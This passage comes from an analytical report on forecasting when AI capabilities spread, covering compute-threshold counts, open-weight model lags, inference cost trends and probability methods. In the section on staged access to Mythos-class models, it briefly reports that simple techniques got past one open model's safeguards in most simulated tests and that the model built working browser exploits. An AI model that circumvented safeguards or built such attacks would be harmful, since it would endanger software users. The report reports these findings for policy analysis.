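| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations rises by more each year, but the percentage increase shrinks, from 71% in 2026 to 41% in 2028. In contrast, the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, so a capability defined relative to the frontier doesn't become more common.

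So far the 10²⁵ forecast looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced roughly two models a month above that threshold during 2024. Adding two a month to the 33 models of mid-2025 gives 45 by the end of that year, which matches the forecast's median. The same pace would give about 69 by the end of 2026, which is below the median but well inside the interval. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens more models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months, which also fits the forecast.

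The observed count is also uncertain, because Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Eight of the 33 models counted have no numerical estimate of training compute, so the list is little help in checking the forecast for 10²⁶ operations. Only two models on it, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that level, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is labelled speculative.

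Kumar and Manning also tested their model against observed counts from 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years, and four of the twelve counts above fixed thresholds were zero. Two appendix tables that should describe different scenarios contain identical numbers, so the main results in the table above are safer to quote.

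A second forecast shows how much the result depends on the method. Epoch AI used the same database but extrapolated the number of models instead of dividing up total compute. It forecast around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It forecast 80 for 2028. If that figure is also for the start of the year, Kumar and Manning's comparable figure is 47, and they reach 81 a year later. Epoch's scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80 models.

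Both forecasts depend heavily on how developers divide compute among models. In Kumar and Manning's example, there is room for about 5 models in each tenfold range of sizes if the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, and for 56 if it uses only 5%. Epoch AI found that its counts were consistently sensitive to the spread of compute across models and to the total number of models. Hardware price-performance again mattered least, with hardly any effect.

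### From models to able organisations

Counting models overstates the number of organisations, because the leading companies release several each. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the average stayed at 2.75 models per developer, the 165 models Kumar and Manning project for the end of 2028 would come from about 60 developers, with a range of 37 to 111. Even 60 is probably too high, since the same companies will keep releasing models. In a statement quoted in *AI Act Documents*, drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under its systemic-risk rules. They warned that the threshold might soon no longer identify only the most advanced models.

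In another respect, the counts are too low because they include only organisations that trained a large model and made it public. Many more could have afforded to but had no reason to try. Forecasts about misuse depend on how many organisations could train such a model, while the number that do is more useful for forecasts about competition between developers.

Both forecasts also hold the compute threshold fixed, although the compute that a capability requires keeps falling. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its model because the estimates were too uncertain. A forecaster can include it by lowering the threshold every year, but should apply each new threshold only to new models. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ operations until the end of 2026 and 10²⁵ from then on. Kumar and Manning's medians put 24 models above the first threshold by the end of 2026 and about 40 new models above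 the second during 2027. That makes roughly 64 capable models by the end of 2027, compared with 47 under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. Their total of 117 models above 10²⁵ would be too high, because it includes GPT-4 and other old models trained with less efficient methods.

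## Ways to gain access without paying for training

Most organisations that use an AI capability never train a model that has it. They use open-weight models or paid services, either of which can make a capability widely available long before many organisations could afford to train such a model. But both depend on what a few developers decide to release, so the date of wide availability can change for reasons unrelated to cost.

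### How long GPT-3 took to spread

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and at first sold access only to customers it picked from a waiting list. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) dates GPT-3's full release to November 2021, 18 months later. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, but gave the full version only to researchers who applied for it. The public could first download a model that large for free in July 2022, when an international group of researchers released BLOOM, more than two years after OpenAI described GPT-3.

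Ben Cottier concluded in 2022 that limited access to compute had been the biggest obstacle to other developers replicating GPT-3, followed by a lack of expertise. BLOOM's developers got compute by training on a French public supercomputer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost only about $2 million to train, which many companies could have afforded in 2020, so a forecast based on cost alone would have put the first open release much too early.

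### Current lags

Open-weight models now follow closed ones much more closely. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar lags at release, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

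Lags are longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Using its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

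Two other sources cover more kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to give a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

| What the tests measure | Open-weight models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
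| General ability, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 6 months |
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | Average of the best models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task | Fitted trend | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | Best models | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch's index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
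| Cybersecurity, AISI's tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

### Why the measures differ

Much of the variation in lag estimates comes from what each test measures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. AISI found that the same two models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity. A forecast for one capability should therefore use a lag measured on similar tasks, if one exists.

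The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on which closed models are counted, and including those with restricted access can only lengthen it. Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch's cybersecurity index also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations.

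An open model's lag depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The lag at release is the right figure for forecasting when a capability first becomes downloadable, since the lag on a later day measures how old the best downloadable capability is by then.

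A lag in months can also look small when the gap in ability is large. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points in early 2026. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month lag and the 8-point gap can both be right because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to reach a given open model's score may already be well above it, and later closed models may score higher still.

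Finally, the scores are uncertain. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range more than eight months before Kimi, while even GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, had not reached the top. Averaging over many models reduces this error, so an average lag is more reliable than the lag of any one release.

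The evidence doesn't show open models' lag shrinking steadily. Epoch's average for general ability was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, only five months after Llama 3.1 405B had come within 71 days on Raschka's measure. Mozilla estimates that the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems more likely to reflect noisy data than a real trend, since none of the other measures show the lag disappearing.

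### Running a downloaded model

Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of almost fourteen H100s. Two eight-chip servers would be enough, at about $44 an hour based on the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour. A small company can afford that for a short project. Running the servers continuously would cost about $380,000 a year, so most users would do better to pay a hosting company that spreads the cost over many customers.

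Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year, and more recent data fit this finding. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch's index in February 2026, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 ten months earlier. A model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, so it fits on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Compression can lower the score a little, and small models may do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

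### Staged access to Anthropic's Mythos models

A developer that sells access to a model can start with a few chosen users and open it to everyone later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

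On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. Paying customers therefore got most of the Mythos class's capabilities about two months after the restricted release, but not the most dangerous ones.

Those skills became available through open-weight models instead. By September, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but independent evidence also shows GLM-5.3 is capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, on users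 who had not yet received the update.

| Date in 2026 | What became available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations |
| June | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards | Paying customers |
| By September | GLM-5.3, with similar skill at building attacks | Anyone with enough hardware |
| November | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with enough hardware |

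AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that open models continued to follow closed ones. On three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a long attack, Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos irrelevant. That is right about the long run, since the restriction couldn't stop the capability from spreading. But the restriction still mattered because it gave defenders about five months to find and fix flaws. A forecast about misuse should therefore give the date of unrestricted access, which can come months after the first public service.

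### How fast running costs fall

Once a model is available, the cost of running it determines how many people can use it and for what. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured this cost from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest listed price per token, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

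| Benchmark | Fall in cost at a given score (90% interval) | Same, for all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× a year (2.4× to 11.5×) | 3.8× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× a year (5.3× to 25.9×) | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7× a year (0.7× to 32×) | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise their main results as 5× to 10× a year. The software estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in costs.

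Some other estimates are higher and some are lower. Roodman and Bye found an overall decline of 13× a year, with declines of 7× to 10× on games and 16× to 19× on mathematics. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token fell at very different rates across tasks between April 2023 and March 2025, a range that Gundlach and colleagues cite as 10× to 1,000× a year. Reasoning models generate many more tokens, so a lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper.

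*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1×. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because tokens per task grew faster than the price per token fell. Much of the difference is probably because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by a factor of 1.6.

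The newest capabilities get cheaper fastest. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31× a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7× for the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score initially falls 75× a year, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If the decline slows steadily from 75× to 4.7× a year, the cost falls about 350-fold over the two years. A forecaster who kept using the initial rate would predict a 5,600-fold fall.

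Further declines are uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that very small models may never have strong general skills as agents, however much they learn from larger ones. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggests that developers may be selling at a loss, in which case some of the price decline is a subsidy that investors could withdraw.

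Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark has grown 3× to 18× a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A newly released capability may therefore be available to everyone in principle but too expensive for most uses. Suppose a task costs $30 at first and is worth doing at $1. Its cost reaches $1 after 1.3 years if it falls 13× a year, 2.1 years at 5×, and 4.6 years at Zhu's 2.1×.

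### Why training costs still matter

Someone has to pay to train an open-weight model before anyone can download it. The cost of training therefore affects people who only download models, because it determines when a mid-sized developer can afford to train one and release it for free.

Epoch AI's data suggest that lower training requirements have driven much of the recent progress in open models. Seven models that Chinese developers released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At DeepSeek's price for V3, each final run would cost $6 million to $9 million. Scores on Epoch's index rose from 142.2 for an updated DeepSeek-R1 to 148.2 for Kimi K2.5 over that period, while training compute grew by less than half. GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scored only two points higher with an estimated eleven times as much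 compute, though Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. The cost estimates exclude experiments and the training of any teacher models.

The waiting-time formula can show how one release changes the date when everyone else gains access. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and a developer with $30 million would release a model with that capability as soon as it could afford to train one. As in the earlier examples, hardware improves 1.37× a year. The table compares the developer's wait with that of a laboratory that has $1 million and trains its own model.

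| Efficiency growth | Developer with $30 million | Laboratory with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 14 months | 4.6 years |
| 10× a year | 5.5 months | 1.8 years |
| 50× a year | 3.4 months | 1.1 years |

Downloading the developer's model saves the laboratory more than a year if training costs fall at the 10× rate and more than three years at the 2× rate, so an open release matters most when costs fall slowly. The actual release would come somewhat later than these dates because training and testing take time.

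Cheaper training also makes access less dependent on any one developer. If two developers can afford to train the model and each has an independent 50% chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release is 75%. With five developers, it is 97%. But some events, such as an effective ban, would stop all releases at once. If a ban has a 20% chance of happening, the two figures drop to 60% and 78%, and adding more developers could never raise the chance above 80%.

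### Decisions to withhold weights

Developers may stop releasing the weights of their best models for commercial reasons. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so the launch is only limited evidence of a new policy. Meta's change is clearer, because it released the Llama models for download but offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026. Other developers, including Amazon with Ergo, have moved toward open release.

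Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. That is plausible, since a developer that gives away its weights still has to pay for the next training run. By Raschka's figures, without Chinese models the best open-weight model on December 3 would have been about six months behind instead of three. This gives a rough idea of what would happen if Chinese releases stopped, but the long-run effect could be larger because American developers can also learn from those releases.

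### Limits on distillation

Training on the outputs of closed models, known as distillation, helps some developers catch up, and American companies and officials want to restrict it. OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

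Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quotes an unnamed US official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, effective restrictions on distillation could leave open-weight models considerably further behind. They would do less to slow the spread of older capabilities, because developers could still distill open-weight models that already have them.

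### Export controls and bans

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

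The draft doesn't amount to a ban on open weights, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after it appeared. But licensing would let the Chinese government delay a particular model. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. New rules can change the date of wide availability only for future capabilities, because releases are irreversible.

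### Removing hazardous training material

A developer can also release a model but try to leave out a dangerous skill. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. In AISI's tests, the released model still had enough skill to match Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges.

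More thorough removal might work better, but people who have the weights could train the model further on the missing material, probably for far less than the cost of training a new model. Removal would therefore delay the skill less than withholding the weights would. If developers are likely to filter their data, a forecaster could reasonably add a few months to the date for a hazardous skill, but Kimi's scores give little reason to add years.

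## Building and reporting a probability forecast

A laboratory with $1 million might gain a capability in one year or in five, by training its own model or by downloading someone else's. A single date conceals that spread. A probability forecast instead gives the chance of access by each of several dates, and building one takes six steps:

1. Name the test and score that stand for the capability, including the version of the test.
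2. Name the group and its budget, and state what the budget has to cover.
3. List the routes by which the group could gain access.
4. Give each uncertain input a distribution, meaning a set of possible values with a probability for each.
5. State which inputs tend to move together.
6. Draw a value for every input, calculate the date, repeat this thousands of times, and report how often the group has access by each date.

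People often skip the second and third steps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models decisions to keep AI weights private, advises reviewers to name each affected population and list its alternatives before claiming that a restriction gains time.

Epoch AI built its 2023 model of transformative AI in a similar way. The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Epoch at first rescaled the results so that all the probability fell within this century, but it dropped this step in January 2024, which left 9% for later dates or never. Forecasts of when a capability becomes widely available also need to leave some probability for dates beyond the forecast period or never. Epoch also fixed a bug that made the compute requirement far too low in a small percentage of simulations. Checking a simulation against a small hand calculation helps catch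 such errors.

### A forecast worked by hand

In the earlier example, a group has $1 million and hardware improves 1.37× a year. Suppose efficiency grows 2×, 10× or 50× a year and the capability costs $30 million, $100 million or $300 million to train today, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the low, middle and high values of each input. On a logarithmic scale, these weights give nearly the same average and spread as a bell curve with the three values at its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so they suit an 80% interval like Ho's.

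The waiting-time formula gives nine dates, one for each combination of rate and cost. If the rate and the cost are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of its two weights. For example, the slowest rate and the lowest cost each have a weight of 0.3, so the probability of that combination is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

| Efficiency growth | $30 million | $100 million | $300 million |
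|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 3.4 years (9%) | 4.6 years (12%) | 5.7 years (9%) |
| 10× a year | 1.3 years (12%) | 1.8 years (16%) | 2.2 years (12%) |
| 50× a year | 0.8 years (9%) | 1.1 years (12%) | 1.3 years (9%) |

The weighted average is 2.4 years, while the median is 1.8, the same as the central case.

The chance of access by a given date is the total probability of the combinations that allow access by then. After two years, all three combinations at 50× a year (30%) and the two cheaper ones at 10× (28%) allow access, so the chance is 58%. The table compares these results with those from smooth bell curves.

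| Time from now | Chance of access, nine combinations | Chance of access, bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 10% |
| 2 years | 58% | 59% |
| 3 years | 70% | 80% |
| 4 years | 79% | 87% |
| 5 years | 91% | 91% |
| 6 years | 100% | 93% |

The columns differ most at the three-year mark, because none of the nine dates falls between 2.2 and 3.4 years. The nine combinations also make access look certain within six years. The bell curves give a 7% chance of a longer wait, including a 2% chance that efficiency worsens faster than hardware improves and the cost never reaches $1 million. Any chance of "never" makes the average wait infinite, so a published forecast should instead give the median wait and the chance of access by each date.

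### Inputs that move together

The nine probabilities treat the starting cost and its rate of decline as independent. But a frontier model may be expensive because its developer used inefficient methods, as critics of Scher's analysis suspected of Grok 3. Competitors could then match it cheaply within months, so higher starting costs would go with faster declines. If a $30 million starting cost always fell 2× a year, a $100 million cost 10× and a $300 million cost 50×, the forecast wait would range from 1.3 to 3.4 years.

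A capability can also be expensive because it is hard to achieve, in which case its cost might fall slowly. If the highest cost always went with the slowest decline, the dates would run from 0.8 to 5.7 years. That range is more than twice as wide as before, although the distribution of each input and the median of 1.8 years are unchanged.

Some methods yield larger gains in larger training runs, as Davidson describes, so a forecast for a small budget should assume a slightly lower rate of efficiency improvement than one for a large budget.

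### Adding released weights

The group in the example may not need to train anything. It has access as soon as either route opens, so the forecaster calculates the chance that both are still closed. If the routes are independent:

P(no access by t) = P(training still too expensive at t) × P(no suitable model released by t)

Open-weight models' recent lags of three to seven months are a starting point for estimating when capabilities will become available through an open-weight release, but a poor guide to any one capability. AISI warns that the lag it measured in cybersecurity doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The release probabilities below are therefore invented, and they stay below 100% because developers or governments might stop releases altogether.

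Suppose there is a 70% chance that a suitable model is released within two years. Training is still too expensive in 42% of cases and no model is available in 30%, so the chance of no access is 0.42 × 0.30, or about 13%.

However, the routes probably aren't independent, because the developers who release models also benefit from efficiency gains. Suppose the chance of a release within two years is 50% if efficiency grows 2× a year, 70% at 10× and 90% at 50×. The average is still 70%. But at 2× a year, the group can't afford training within two years at any of the three starting costs, so it has access only if a model is released. This case adds 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, to the chance of no access. At 10×, training is still too expensive in 30% of cases and no model is released in 30%, which adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6%. At 50×, the group can always afford training by then. The total chance of no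 access is about 19% instead of 13%.

The table shows the same method applied to three dates. The release chances at the three rates are 40%, 60% and 80% for one year, and 60%, 80% and 90% for three years.

| Time from now | Can afford training | Can download a model | Either, if independent | Either, if both depend on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 years | 58% | 70% | 87% | 81% |
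| 3 years | 70% | 77% | 93% | 88% |

Dependence between the two routes hardly changes the one-year figure, but it raises the chance of still having no access after three years from 7% to 12%, because the second route tends to fail in the same circumstances as the first.

The effect can also go the other way. If governments responded to fast progress by restricting releases, the two-year release chances might be 90% at the slow rate and 50% at the fast one. The chance of access by either route would then be 93%, because each route would tend to be available when the other was not. If nothing is known about the dependence between the routes, chances of 58% and 70% imply only that the combined chance is between 70% and 100%.

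### Four ways to represent the uncertainty

**A single rate with an interval** is easy to calculate and explain, but it doesn't show why the forecaster is uncertain. Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year gives waits of 1.1 to 4.6 years in the $100 million example. Two forecasters could publish this same interval for different reasons. One may be unsure which measurement of past progress is right, while the other trusts the measurements but expects the rate to change. Better historical data would narrow only the first forecaster's interval.

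**A mixture of trend cases.** The forecaster gives a weight to each of the earlier cases of slower, continuing and faster progress. At 3×, 10× and 30× a year, the waits are 3.3, 1.8 and 1.2 years. Trends do break, which gives this approach some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Progress sped up on both measures, but at different times and by different amounts, so past data don't settle how fast the fast case should be.

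The weights are even harder to choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The report describes all four as plausible but gives no probabilities, so a reader who needs a date must supply the weights. A mixture of scenarios also leaves out the outcomes between them unless the forecaster adds variation within each one.

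**A random walk.** Farmer and Lafond's rule for other technologies combines an average yearly fall in cost with random shocks. In a continuous version of their simple rule, the first moment at which the cost reaches the budget follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, which has a longer tail towards late dates than towards early ones:

mean wait = g ÷ μ

variance of the wait = g × σ² ÷ μ³

Here g is the gap between cost and budget, μ is the average fall in cost each year, and σ is the typical yearly shock, all in orders of magnitude. In the $100 million example, the gap is 2 and the cost falls by 1.14 a year at the central rate. With the invented σ of 0.2 used earlier, the mean wait is 1.8 years and the standard deviation is 0.23 years, which gives an 80% interval of about 1.5 to 2.1 years.

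That interval is far too narrow, because the formula treats the average rate as known. If efficiency grows 2× a year, the mean wait is 4.6 years, and the same shocks give it a standard deviation of almost a year. A forecaster can account for uncertainty about the average rate by giving each case in a mixture its own random walk.

The random walk has two other weaknesses. It records the first time the cost reaches the budget, but a rise in chip rents like the one in 2026 could push the cost back above it. It also spreads progress over many small shocks, whereas *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) argues that progress comes in irregular jumps. The paper recommends tracking the time since the last substantial advance as well as the current frontier.

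Experts can consider things that past data leave out, such as a planned ban or an unpublished method, but a probability alone doesn't show the reasons behind it. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. A forecaster who used these answers as the weight for a fast case would get chances of very early access that differ by a factor of 2.5, and couldn't tell from the numbers which group had better reasons.

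The best default for AI costs is a mixture of cases with variation inside each one, because the largest uncertainty is about which rate applies. Expert judgement is then most useful for setting the weight of each case, where readers can see it and disagree. Epoch AI warns that any model that extrapolates trends can overstate the chance of especially long waits. Its 2023 model gave a median date of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

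### Updating on new models

New evidence should change the weights. Suppose that after one year, the least compute known to produce a model with the capability has fallen to a fifth of the original amount, and that such measurements are typically off by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. Bayes' rule multiplies each case's old weight by how well the case fits the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. On a scale where an exact match scores 1, the slow case (2× a year) scores 0.61, the central case 0.75 and the fast case (50× a year) 0.04. The fast case drops from 30% to 3%, while the slow case rises from 30% to 37%.

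Time passing without the expected price drop is also evidence. If training still costs more than $1 million after two years, that rules out five of the nine combinations. The probability of the slow case rises from 30% to 71%, and the average remaining wait falls only from 2.4 years to 1.9. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in its 2023 model because training runs of about 10²⁵ operations had not produced transformative AI.

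This reasoning needs an estimate of the current cost. The mere absence of a cheap model is much weaker evidence, because an organisation that could afford to train one may have no reason to, or may keep the model private.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave forecasters more direct evidence in December 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these include some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute.

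The forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, and worries that agreements based on monitoring large clusters may already be out of date. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov's narrower reading is safer, because a forecast about the Mythos class depends on how much compute that class used, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

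If a forecaster had assumed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a model that actually took 10²⁶, the correction would bring the central date forward by five months. But McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A laboratory without Anthropic's methods would need more compute to match the model, so its date should move by less.

### Scoring dated forecasts

The Brier score grades a probability forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of when a capability will become widely available can receive one score for each date it covers.

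The nine combinations gave chances of 9%, 58%, 70%, 79% and 91% that the group would have access by the end of each of the first five years. If the group gains access during the third year, the forecast's five scores average 0.10, compared with 0.20 for a rival who predicted the second year with certainty. If access comes in the second year, the rival gets a perfect 0 and the probability forecast averages 0.07.

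One such result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because all five scores depend on the same event. Publishing forecasts for several capabilities and budgets gives more evidence, although an error in a shared efficiency rate would affect all of them at once. Forecasters should also state in advance whose compute estimates will count and what happens if the test changes, the problem that made Scher's prediction for September 2026 impossible to resolve.

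### The range in the International AI Safety Report

Governments are likely to take their figures from summaries such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so its wording matters. It says that studies suggest efficiency improvements of 3× a year but cannot rule out rates from 2× to 6×. It doesn't say how likely a rate outside that range is. The range also leaves out Ho and colleagues' later, wider interval. Ho's central estimate of 10×, from the same month, is above the report's range, even though Ho is in the report's writing group.

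Bengio and colleagues project that models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 if progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates. This projection doesn't follow from their range of estimates. The Safety Report came out in February 2026, so "by 2030" means about four years, or five if it includes 2030.

| Efficiency growth | Fall in required compute over four years | Over five years |
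|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| 3× a year | 81-fold | 243-fold |
| 6× a year | 1,296-fold | 7,776-fold |

A 10-fold to 100-fold fall over four years corresponds to 1.8× to 3.2× a year, which is the lower part of the range. Over five years, the same falls correspond to 1.6× to 2.5× a year, which makes the mismatch worse. The Safety Report uses five years elsewhere, when it projects that growth of 5× a year would increase the largest models' training compute roughly 3,000-fold by 2030. At 6× a year, a 100-fold fall would take 2.6 years and end by autumn 2028.

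The difference is large enough to mislead a regulator. Suppose a capability needed 10²⁶ operations in early 2026. Under the projection, it would still need at least 10²⁴ operations in early 2030, or about $1.6 million of computing at DeepSeek's 2024 price. If the requirement fell by a factor of 6 each year, it would need about 8 × 10²² operations, or roughly $120,000. The report's broader advice, that regulators need rules that can adapt to rapid changes in the rate of progress, is sound, but the correct figure would support it better.

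### Choosing which dates to plan for

The median is rarely the right date to plan around, because being early and being late have different costs. Suppose a defender could be ready before a dangerous capability spreads or after. If each year of being late costs nine times as much as each year of being ready too early, the cheapest plan is to be ready by the date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival. In general, that chance should be:

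cost of a year too early ÷ (cost of a year too early + cost of a year too late)

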